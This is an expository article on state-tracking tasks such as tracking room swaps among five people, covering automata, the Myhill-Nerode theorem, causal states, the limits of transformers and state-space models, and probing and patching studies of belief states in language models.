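# State-tracking tasks that cannot be predicted without latent state

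## Predicting symbols that depend on a hidden state

In a state-tracking task, a system reads a series of updates to a small world and must determine the world's state after the last one. Machine-learning researchers use such tasks to study what information a system needs to predict a sequence correctly and which neural networks can compute that information. Most of the mathematics predates neural networks and comes from automata theory, group theory and the study of Boolean circuits.

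### Five people, five rooms

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested language models on documents that begin by listing five people and the room each one is in. The documents continue with 100, 300 or 1,000 numbered lines of the form "X and Y swapped rooms" and end with a question about where everyone is.

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve start in rooms 1 to 5, in that order. Ann and Cara swap rooms, then Cara and Eve, then Ann and Ben. Ann is now in room 2. If Ben and Cara had made the first swap instead, Ann would be in room 3. The last two swaps are the same in both sequences, so nobody can work out Ann's room from them alone, and adding the same thousand swaps to both sequences would not help. Repeating a swap undoes it, so no swap can turn two different arrangements into the same one. A different first swap therefore leaves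 someone in a different room at the end if the later swaps are the same, though not necessarily Ann.

A next-symbol predictor reads a sequence from left to right and guesses the next symbol at each point, usually by giving a probability for every candidate. Developers train language models this way, with words and pieces of words as the symbols. After "Ann is in room", the next symbol should be a number. The correct number depends on the current arrangement of the five people, which the word "room" doesn't indicate. That arrangement is the latent state, meaning the information about the past, beyond the current symbol, that a predictor needs to predict what follows.

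The latent state here is small. Five people can occupy five rooms in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so seven bits are enough to record the current arrangement. The difficulty is updating that record correctly after every line, not storing it.

Predicting most of the document does not require knowing who is in which room. If the swaps are random, that knowledge does not help a predictor guess the next pair of names. The arrangement matters only where the text discloses somebody's room. In a text that never did so, the arrangement would not count as latent state, because nothing that followed would depend on it. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this point in its experiments. Earlier tests often required a network to turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of states, whereas language models train on next-symbol prediction. The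 paper recasts the task as the record of an interactive programming session, where variables change and an occasional print command shows their values. Predicting the next symbol then requires the state wherever a value is printed.

### Switches, rooms and permutations

The standard mathematical model of such a world is the finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves from state to state as it reads symbols. The textbook definition, as in *Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024), has five ingredients:

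- a finite set of states;
- a finite alphabet of input symbols;
- a starting state;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state;
- a set of accepting states, which turns the final state into a yes or a no.

The run of the automaton on an input x₁x₂…xₙ is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the starting state and sₜ = δ(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) for each t from 1 to n.

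The smallest interesting case is a light switch, an example from *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024). The switch is either off or on. The symbol 1 flips it and the symbol 0 leaves it alone. If the switch starts off, the input 0011 produces the states off, off, off, on, off, including the starting state. The light is on at the end exactly when the number of ones is odd, so tracking the switch amounts to computing the parity of the number of ones.

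The room-swap story is also an automaton, with 120 states and ten input symbols, one for each pair of people. Its transition function has 1,200 entries, compared with four for the switch. The question "Is Ann in room 2?" corresponds to an accepting set of 24 states, since the other four people can fill the remaining rooms in 24 ways.

The light switch and the room swaps differ in size, but the more important difference is that order matters for the swaps. Shuffling the input to the light switch doesn't change the result, because only the number of flips counts. If Ann and Ben swap rooms first and Ben and Cara second, Ann finishes in room 2; in the reverse order she finishes in room 3. Order-dependence alone does not make a task hard, however. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that constant-depth circuits can solve the three-object version, even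 though order matters there too. The difficulty changes at five objects, for an algebraic reason.

A permutation of five objects is a rule for rearranging them, and composing permutations means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as applying several in turn. Li and colleagues write a permutation as a string of digits. For example, 42315 sends the first object to the fourth position and the fourth to the first, and leaves the others in place. Applied to ABCDE, it gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 to that result gives DBAEC. The permutation 32514 takes ABCDE directly to DBAEC, so it is the composition of the two.

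All 120 permutations of five objects, together with this operation, form the group S5. Every permutation is a combination of swaps, so a list of room swaps can produce any element of S5. The word problem of a group is the task of computing the product of a sequence of its elements. Li and colleagues call each element in the sequence an action and each running product a state. In the story, each line of the document is an action, and the arrangement after it is a state. The product is associative, which matters a great deal for parallel computation because one can multiply the first two actions, separately multiply the next two, and then combine the results.

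Researchers like the room-swap task because its state is exactly defined. The state is one of 120 arrangements, and a few lines of ordinary code can compute the right one. In a novel, people can disagree about what belongs to the state of the world, and so about whether a reader or a program has kept track of it. The exact definition allows several tests of whether a model tracks the state. One is to compare its answers with the true arrangement after histories of any length. Another is to use pairs of histories that lead to the same arrangement. For example, swapping Ann with Ben and then Ben with Cara gives the same arrangement as swapping Ann with Cara and then Ann with Ben, so a correct predictor must make the same predictions after both histories, whatever follows.

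Other checks examine the network's internal activations. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover the state from these activations. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses in its answer, they also used patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different input and tests whether the answer changes.

Li and colleagues cite a 1980s result by the complexity theorist David Barrington, which shows that simulating any finite automaton, or evaluating a formula made of ANDs and ORs, can be converted into tracking permutations of five or more objects. A limit on permutation tracking is therefore informative about the other two tasks.

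### Layers and loops

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each symbol as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes, for every position, a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The weights depend on how closely the vectors match. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. Each layer processes all positions at once, so no position can use a neighbour's output from the same layer. The number of layers is fixed however long the input is, so a transformer with 60 layers has 60 rounds of computation to predict the next symbol, whether the list of swaps has ten lines or a thousand. If it applied one swap per layer, it would run out of layers after 60 swaps. On longer lists, it has to combine many swaps per layer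 or predict the symbol without applying every swap.

A recurrent network reads the sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector by the rule hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is symbol t and hₜ is the vector after that symbol. The automaton's rule has the same form, so a recurrent network can in principle assign a different vector to each of the 120 arrangements and use f as the transition function. A thousand swaps then take a thousand consecutive steps, which is slow on hardware that gets its speed from parallel computation. Merrill and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks learned to compose permutations with a single layer.

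A model that carries a vector from step to step can still fail at this task if its update function f is too restricted. Merrill and colleagues also studied state-space models, a family that includes S4 and Mamba and restricts the update to hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, multiplication by a matrix plus an input term. These models look recurrent and train faster, but with a fixed number of layers, S4 and Mamba failed to learn the task, just like transformers.

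### Two claims that are easy to confuse

If two histories require different continuations, any predictor that is right after both must respond differently to them. This is true however the predictor works, whether it is a transformer or a lookup table. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) bases its tests of generative models on the underlying idea that two histories are equivalent when exactly the same continuations are acceptable after both. The groups of equivalent histories are called Nerode classes, and a correct predictor has to tell all of them apart. The room-swap story with questions about everyone's room has 120 such classes.

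The information claim does not specify how the predictor tells the cases apart. A transformer has the whole list of swaps in its input, so it could work out the arrangement afresh at every question without keeping anything like a floor plan in between.

The second claim is that some architectures cannot compute the arrangement at every input length, however they are trained. The limits depend on numerical precision. If a transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, the limits are strict and do not rest on a conjecture. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) collects results showing that standard transformers of this sort cannot track even the light switch at every input length. Merrill and colleagues let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. They showed that transformers with this precision and a fixed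 number of layers, along with common state-space models, can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits with counting gates. The S5 word problem, which requires composing permutations of five objects, is among the hardest in NC1, a class that contains TC0 and allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can solve the S5 word problem at every input length.

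Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. According to Merrill and colleagues, no problem solvable in polynomial time has even been proved to lie outside TC0. In *Topology inside NC^1*, Allender, Pochuev and colleagues (2026) describe how little is settled even for weaker circuits, such as constant-depth circuits whose only counting gates test divisibility by one composite number, such as 6. Nobody has ruled out that polynomial-size circuits of this kind can solve every problem solvable in exponential time.

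A recent result in algebraic complexity has not closed the gap. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

The computation claim is also about all lengths together, so it is easy to misapply to an experiment. In November 2026, Lee ran ten current models on 1,000-swap documents and let them reason in writing before they answered. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents, and four of the other models solved none. Three of those four placed fewer people correctly, on average, than the answer "nobody moved" would have. The three perfect scores do not contradict the theorem, because written reasoning gives a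 transformer extra sequential steps, and the theorem covers a transformer that answers without them.

The failures do not confirm that limited depth is the problem either. Lee also asked models for the product of only two permutations. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B got 3 of 100 right and usually just repeated the second permutation. With written steps, it got 96 right. A table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries holds every product of two permutations in S5, and a shallow network has ample room to store it, so a lack of depth is a poor explanation for the 97 errors.

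## The smallest set of states a correct predictor must tell apart

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the basic theorem about what information a predictor must keep at the University of Chicago in 1957. It concerns tasks with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a light is on after a series of flips. Let L be the set of input strings whose correct answer is yes. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the strings uw and vw are both in L or both outside it. If even one continuation puts only one of these strings in L, it distinguishes the two histories, and they are not equivalent. The empty continuation counts, so histories that already need different answers are never equivalent.

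By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can answer correctly on every input if and only if there are finitely many Nerode classes, which are groups of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state per class, and any other correct automaton of that size differs only in the names of its states.

### Why merging two classes causes an error

Suppose an automaton is in the same state after u as after v, although some continuation w distinguishes u from v. Its next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol, so it passes through the same states while reading w in both cases. It therefore gives the same answer for uw and vw, and one of those answers is wrong. A correct automaton thus needs at least as many states as there are classes. The same argument applies to anything that reads its input once and carries information forward in memory, including a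 recurrent network or a person with a notepad.

One state per class is also enough. The states are the classes themselves, and the machine starts in the class of the empty history. When it is in the class of u and reads the symbol x, it moves to the class of ux. This rule is well defined because all histories in a class lead to the same new class. If some w distinguished ux from vx, then x followed by w would distinguish u from v, so u and v would not be in the same class. The machine answers yes in the classes whose members belong to L. After any history it is in that history's class, so its answer is correct.

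The same reasoning shows that the smallest correct automaton is unique. In a correct automaton, all histories that lead to the same state belong to the same class. An automaton with no spare states therefore has exactly one state for each class, and its transitions must match those of the machine just described.

Parity divides histories into two classes, those with an even number of ones and those with an odd number, which require different answers even before any further input. Two histories in the same class require the same answer whatever input follows, so one bit of memory is enough for inputs of any length.

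For the room swaps, the number of states needed depends on the question. If the only question is ever "Is Ann in room 2?", the 120-state automaton is correct but much larger than necessary. The predictor only needs to remember who is in room 2, because a swap that names that person also names the new occupant. This takes five states, one per possible occupant. If the question is "Which room is Ann in?", the predictor must know where everyone is, so it needs all 120 states. Any two different arrangements put at least one person other than Ann, say Dev, in different rooms, and if the text continues "Ann and Dev swapped rooms", Ann ends up in a different room in each case.

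The word problem of S5 also has 120 classes, since the same proof works when there are more than two possible answers. Tracking them takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of memory, whether the input has ten symbols or a million. If a document contains only swaps, a predictor that knows the line number needs one bit less, because sixty of the arrangements can be reached only by an even number of swaps and the other sixty only by an odd number.

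Some tasks have infinitely many classes, so no finite automaton can solve them. One example is checking whether brackets are correctly nested, because each depth of open brackets is a separate class.

### When the prediction is a probability

A language model gives probabilities rather than a yes or no, so two histories that allow the same continuations can still need different predictions if one makes some continuation more likely. James Crutchfield and Karl Young dealt with this in 1989 by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for all futures. These groups, called causal states, and the probabilities of moving between them on each symbol form a model called the ε-machine. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) describes it as a probabilistic extension of the minimal automaton.

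Two histories belong to the same causal state only if they give the same probabilities for all futures. If questions about rooms appear in a document only after line 1,000, every arrangement gives the same probabilities for line 2, but the arrangements are still different causal states. To find the causal states, group histories by their forecast for the next symbol, then split any group whose histories give different forecasts for the next two symbols, and so on. The final number of groups may be far larger than the first. Travers and Crutchfield cite processes with infinitely many causal states but only finitely many different next-symbol forecasts.

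Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the causal states are the best states for prediction. Their proofs measure uncertainty by entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, … the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. They compared the causal states with every other way of sorting histories into states, and proved three things:

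- **Causal states are maximally predictive.** For any number of future symbols, no other sorting leaves less uncertainty. A state is a function of the history, so knowing the state cannot help more than knowing the history. The causal state helps just as much, because all the histories in it give the same forecast.
- **They are minimal.** Suppose another sorting predicts equally well. None of its states can mix histories from two causal states, since averaging two different forecasts makes the result more uncertain. Each of its states therefore lies inside one causal state, and the sorting is at least as fine.
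- **They are unique.** A sorting that predicts equally well and has the same entropy consists of the causal states under other names.

The last two statements exclude sets of histories with probability zero. The proofs also assume a stationary process, one whose statistics do not change over time. The Myhill–Nerode theorem does not use probabilities, so it counts a class even if its histories almost never occur.

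### How much the past stores and how much the future shows

The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states, C = −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ, where πᵢ is the long-run probability of state i. It is the average amount of information about the past that a predictor must store to predict optimally. The excess entropy E is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

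In the even process, a standard example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and if it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. The causal states are "even" and "odd", so the process behaves like the light switch in the previous section, except that a 0 can occur only when the switch is off, and it leaves the switch off.

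The process enters "odd" only from "even", and does so half the time. In the long run, "odd" is therefore half as probable as "even", so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The statistical complexity is about 0.918 bits. The next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty in the even state and none in the odd state, which averages to 2/3 of a bit.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, point out that no finite list of conditional probabilities can represent the even process. A run of ones can be longer than any fixed window of recent symbols, and the window then doesn't show whether the run's length is even. A window is usually enough in practice, though. The last ten symbols are all ones with probability 1/32, so a predictor that sees only those ten can determine the state in 31 positions out of 32. A test on short or typical sequences could easily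 fail to distinguish this predictor from one that tracks the state.

The excess entropy of the even process is also 0.918 bits, because someone who sees only the future output can recover the present state. The number of ones before the next 0 is even if the present state is "even" and odd if it is "odd".

C can be larger than E. The golden mean process produces binary sequences without two zeros in a row. A 0 is always followed by a 1, and after a 1 a fair coin decides the next symbol. The causal states are "last symbol 0" and "last symbol 1", with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so C is again 0.918 bits, but Barnett and Crutchfield report that E is only 0.252 bits. A predictor has to know whether the last symbol was 0, because that determines whether another 0 is possible. But if the next symbol is 1, both states lead to "last symbol 1", so nothing later shows whether that 1 was forced or came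 from the coin.

In general, C exceeds E by the uncertainty about the present causal state that remains after seeing the entire future. *Equality conditions for internal entropies of certain classical and quantum models* (Gmeiner, 2011) shows that, for processes with finitely many causal states, C is larger than E if and only if two different causal states can produce the same symbol and move to the same next state.

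Excess entropy can also be calculated from the symbols alone. In *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010) describe how the entropy of a block of n symbols approaches a straight line, E + hn, where E is the excess entropy and h is the uncertainty each new symbol adds. In the golden mean process, the first symbol has an entropy of 0.918 bits and each later one adds 0.667, so the block's entropy is 0.252 + 0.667n. Excess entropy is only a lower limit on the memory needed for prediction. It is also the same when the sequence is reversed, although predicting a sequence and reconstructing its past generally require different machines, as Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) note in *Taxonomy of Prediction*.

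### State that no later symbol reveals

In an endless list of random room swaps that never shows who is in which room, the probabilities of future swaps are the same whatever swaps came before. The process therefore has one causal state, and its statistical complexity is zero.

Now let each step be a question with probability q, and a random swap otherwise. Each question asks which room one of the five people is in, with the person chosen at random, and the text immediately gives the correct answer. For any nonzero q, there are 120 causal states, all equally probable in the long run, and C is 6.9 bits. E is also 6.9 bits, because different arrangements stay different under the same swap and Gmeiner's condition never holds.

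Ignoring the arrangement does hurt prediction less as q gets smaller. A common way to score a probabilistic predictor is by its loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. A predictor that knows the arrangement gives the correct room probability 1 and has zero loss on the answer. One that ignores both the swaps and the earlier answers can do no better than giving each room probability 1/5, for a loss of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per answer. Neither predictor has an advantage in predicting the swaps or who the next question will be about, so ignoring the arrangement adds about q × log₂ 5 bits of loss per step.

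With one question per hundred steps, that is 0.023 bits. Even a perfect predictor loses about 3.39 bits per step, nearly all of it because it must guess which two people swap next. A predictor that doesn't know the arrangement loses about 3.42 bits, or 0.7% more, although it gets four out of five answers wrong. Average loss is a poor test of state tracking when the text rarely reveals the state, and training that minimises average loss does little to teach a model to track it.

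Earlier answers help even a predictor that cannot follow swaps, so the calculation assumes that the predictor ignores them. If the text has just put Ann in room 3, she is still there after k random swaps with probability 1/5 + (4/5)(1/2)ᵏ. After one swap that is 60%, and the expected loss from not knowing her room falls from 2.32 bits to 1.77. After five swaps it is 22.5%, barely better than chance. Frequent questions can therefore make a predictor that only copies the latest answer look competent.

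### Two hidden states and infinitely many predictive ones

So far, the state a predictor needs has matched the state of the world whenever the text contains enough information to determine the world's state. The two differ when the symbols leave the world's state uncertain.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. In A it prints 0, and a fair coin decides whether it stays in A or moves to B. In B the coin decides whether it prints 0 and stays or prints 1 and returns to A. The observer sees only the printed symbols. After a 1 the machine must be in A, but after a 0 it may be in either state, so the observer can only assign a probability to each.

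A belief state is a list of probabilities over hidden states, given everything observed so far. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025), which uses the older name "mixed state", interprets it as the best guess of an observer who knows how the machine works. After each symbol, the observer multiplies each hidden state's current probability by the chance of printing that symbol and moving to each possible next state. The observer then adds up the results for each next state and divides each sum by the total of all the sums to get the new probabilities.

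Suppose A and B are equally likely and the machine prints another 0. It was in A and stayed there with probability 1/4. It ended in B with probability 1/2, made up of 1/4 for moving there from A and 1/4 for staying. The total, 3/4, is the probability of seeing a 0 at all. Dividing by it gives 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Repeating the update gives the following beliefs:

| Zeros since the last 1 | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
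|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| n | 1/(n + 1) | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) |

The last column never repeats a value, so every row is a different causal state. Two hidden states generate the sequence, but exact prediction requires counting the zeros since the last 1, and that count has no upper limit. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) gives the general formula for biased coins, where the causal states also act as a counter.

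Running the machine takes 1 bit of memory, since A and B are equally probable in the long run. Predicting its output optimally takes 2.71 bits. This is consistent with the minimality theorem, which compares ways of sorting histories, because no sorting of histories reveals whether the machine is in A or B after a run of zeros. The ε-machine is the smallest among models in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Gmeiner criticises a common claim that it is the smallest model of any kind.

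Exact prediction requires infinitely many states, but a predictor with eleven is very nearly optimal. It counts the zeros since the last 1 and treats all counts of ten or more as one state. The count is that high only 0.6% of the time, and the forecasts for those counts hardly differ.

Other small machines are harder to approximate. David Blackwell found in the 1950s that even simple hidden-state sources can give an observer infinitely many possible beliefs. The *mess3* generator, discussed in *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), has uncountably many causal states. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) plotted the belief states of several three-state machines and obtained fractals. Statistical complexity is infinite for such a process, so they measured how fast the required memory grows as the predictor distinguishes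 beliefs more finely. Researchers have since recovered such belief states from the activations of trained transformers.

Belief states always contain enough information for optimal prediction, but they can contain more than it requires. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state machine whose observer passes through uncountably many beliefs, all of which give the same forecast. The machine outputs fair coin flips, a process with a single causal state, so a predictor does not need to track the belief at all.

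The room-swap documents avoid this complication. They state the starting arrangement and both names in every swap, so the correct belief always puts probability 1 on a single arrangement. If a line said only that Ann swapped rooms with somebody, four arrangements would be equally likely, and a predictor would have to track all four through the following swaps until an answer ruled some of them out.

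## Having the information versus representing the state

The proof that a predictor cannot merge two Nerode classes assumes that the predictor's memory holds everything it uses from the past. In a recurrent network, that memory is a single vector, so histories that lead to different arrangements must produce different vectors.

But the vector may contain much more than the arrangement. A thousand 32-bit numbers hold 32,000 bits, and recording one swap takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the vector could in principle store a list of the last 9,600 or so swaps. Limited memory would force the network to merge some histories only on longer documents.

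### Why a transformer can wait for the question

A transformer does not have to compress the past into one vector. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes recurrent networks as filtering information when it arrives, and transformers as retaining the history and often selecting from it only when the information is needed. A transformer with enough layers can therefore answer a later question about Ann without having represented the arrangement at line 400.

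Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved this with a small example in *The Belief State Transformer*. A language has two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The symbol after the first letter is always C, so a network can produce the same final vector after A as after B and still predict perfectly. After reading the C, it can look up the first letter and repeat it. Every prediction is right, but the final vector after the first letter is not enough to predict the rest of the sequence.

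A network that predicts several future symbols at once can still fail to represent the state. Hu and colleagues give the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next two letters match and S means that they differ. After either D or S, the second letter is A or B with equal probability, and so is the third. D and S change only which pairs of letters can occur, so a network that predicts each position separately can give D and S the same vector.

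Even when the question comes, the output only has to reflect part of the arrangement. After "Ann is in room", a final vector that contained only Ann's room would give the right next symbol, even though later questions may depend on where the others are.

### Four conditions

Saying that a network represents the arrangement can mean several things. Each condition in the list below adds a requirement to the one before it.

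1. The state is recoverable. Some procedure, however complicated, computes the arrangement from what the network has stored. A transformer has stored the list of swaps, and anyone with the list can apply them in order.
2. The state is easily decodable. A simple readout gives the arrangement, even for lists that played no part in fitting the readout. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum.
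3. The state is causally used. If an experimenter overwrites the encoded arrangement with one that has Ann in room 3, the network answers that Ann is in room 3. If Ann and Ben then swap, it answers that Ben is there.
4. The state is the only thing kept. Ten swaps and a thousand swaps that leave everyone in the same places have the same effect on all later predictions.

A transformer's input can almost always be recovered, in principle, from its internal vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different inputs give different vectors at the last position. The proof covers inputs up to a fixed maximum length and networks with smooth activation functions, and it holds both before training and after any finite number of training steps. According to *Recovering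 Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all these conditions. Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two inputs with the same vector.

After an untrained transformer has read a thousand swaps, its last vector therefore determines the arrangement, at least if its numbers have unlimited precision. But Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a text, which tries candidate symbols one position at a time, needs the vectors at every position. They left the problem of efficiently recovering the text from the last vector alone to future work.

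The theorem also affects the strongest condition, because if different histories never produce exactly the same vector, two different lists of swaps will produce different vectors in a transformer even when they lead to the same arrangement. A useful test therefore has to compare the transformer's predictions after the two lists and allow for small differences.

### What probes and interventions can establish

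*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless copy of the input. In the room-swap case, such a probe could read the list of swaps from the activations and learn to apply them itself. Its success would show only that the list determines the arrangement, which we already know.

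Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, in which the experimenter replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. They tested it on word classes such as noun and verb. In the control version, every word in the vocabulary received one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared, so the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe got 97.2% right on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's score on the real task is weaker evidence about the network, because that probe could also learn most of the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

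For the room swaps, one could assign a random arrangement to each of the 1,000 possible sequences of three swaps and train the probe to predict the arrangement assigned to the last three lines. If the probe did as well on these random labels as on the true arrangements, its accuracy would not show whether the true arrangement is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats low selectivity as leaving open whether a probe relied on relevant structure.

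Control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its method scored 74.48% on a random-label task, although its other experiments had suggested that the method learned little by itself. Activations that identify a word also determine the random tag assigned to it.

A linear probe is also safer here because the arrangement after many swaps is not a weighted sum of the separate swaps. The probe can therefore work on long, unfamiliar lists only if the network has already done most of the composing in its activations. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because a network can use information that no linear probe finds.

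Even a good linear probe cannot show that the network uses the state. Patching and similar interventions can test this, but they need controls too, since almost any large change to the activations will alter the answer. There is evidence that the network uses the state if patching in a different state changes the answer to the one that state implies, and patching in an arbitrary substitute does not have the same effect.

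### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers with four layers and 64 numbers per position. They trained one to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten symbols from *mess3*, the three-state generator whose possible beliefs form a fractal. They then calculated the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the three probabilities.

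The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The match emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. As a control, the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape the same but meant the beliefs no longer matched the histories. The fitted points then collapsed to the centre.

In *mess3* the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, and a linear map converts one into the other, so this result does not show that the transformer encodes anything beyond those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, RRXOR, which outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer who knows where each group of three begins gives the second bit the same probabilities whether the first was 0 or 1, but needs the first bit to predict the third.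 An observer who starts without knowing the position can reach 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol probabilities.

The transformer's activations also encoded these distinctions. Distances between beliefs read from the activations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. However, no single layer contained all the beliefs, and the fit worked only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one vector. The linear map therefore had at least 256 inputs for sequences of at most ten bits, which makes the RRXOR result somewhat weaker evidence than the *mess3* picture. The result meets the decodability condition if "easily" allows a readout across all layers.

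Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs. They also mention that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Correct prediction therefore does not require linear encoding, though training happened to produce it.

The exact calculation of such a belief updates the previous belief after each symbol, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once, which leaves open how a transformer arrives at the belief. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied single-layer transformers trained on versions of *mess3*. They found that attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each symbol so far. The correction for a symbol n places back shrinks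 in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two hidden states. With x = 0.15, a symbol five places back has about 5% of its original weight.

This sum is only an approximation, because a symbol's exact effect depends on the belief before it. The small network after attention then adjusts the approximate beliefs so that they are nearly correct. When x is greater than 1/3, the corrections in the sum alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that one attention head failed in these cases while two succeeded.

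The activations at each position therefore encode the current belief, but the network computes each belief afresh from the symbols instead of updating the previous one. A state can be decodable at every position even if the network recomputes it each time from a stored history.

Later experiments extended the finding to more complicated processes and larger models. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into single symbols. Representing a joint belief about all five processes takes 242 dimensions, while representing a separate belief about each takes 10 in total. The trained transformer used about 10 dimensions and represented each process in its own part of the activation space.

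In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state sources, most of them designed for the study. The models had not been trained on such sources. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the hidden state with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, compared with very low values for shuffled or random beliefs. In two of the four families of sources, the probes recovered more than the next-symbol probabilities could explain.

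Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the encoded belief at the last ten positions, and the model's prediction moved to the one that the new belief implied. Overwriting it with a random belief did not move the prediction there. This is evidence that the model uses the belief to make predictions, but the belief includes the next-symbol probabilities, and changing those may have been enough to change the output. Changing only the rest of the belief did affect later layers, but Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether it affected predictions further ahead. In the room-swap task, an intervention could similarly change the answer about Ann without changing the whole arrangement.

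### Testing whether equivalent histories give equivalent predictions

Researchers can test whether a model merges histories correctly by examining its predictions, without a probe. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues based two such tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

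Next-step accuracy can miss both kinds of failure. The researchers imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, played until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because full columns are rare.

Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, on a street map with 4,580 intersections. The state was the current intersection and the destination. They trained transformers on three sets of routes, written as sequences of directions, and counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave each step a probability above 1%. In the table, distinction precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of correct distinguishing continuations that the model finds.

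| Training routes | Top choice is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

A linear probe on the transformer trained on random walks identified the current intersection 99% of the time. The model distinguished different states almost perfectly, but in half the cases its predictions differed between two routes to the same state. Its activations met the decodability condition, but something besides the current intersection affected its predictions.

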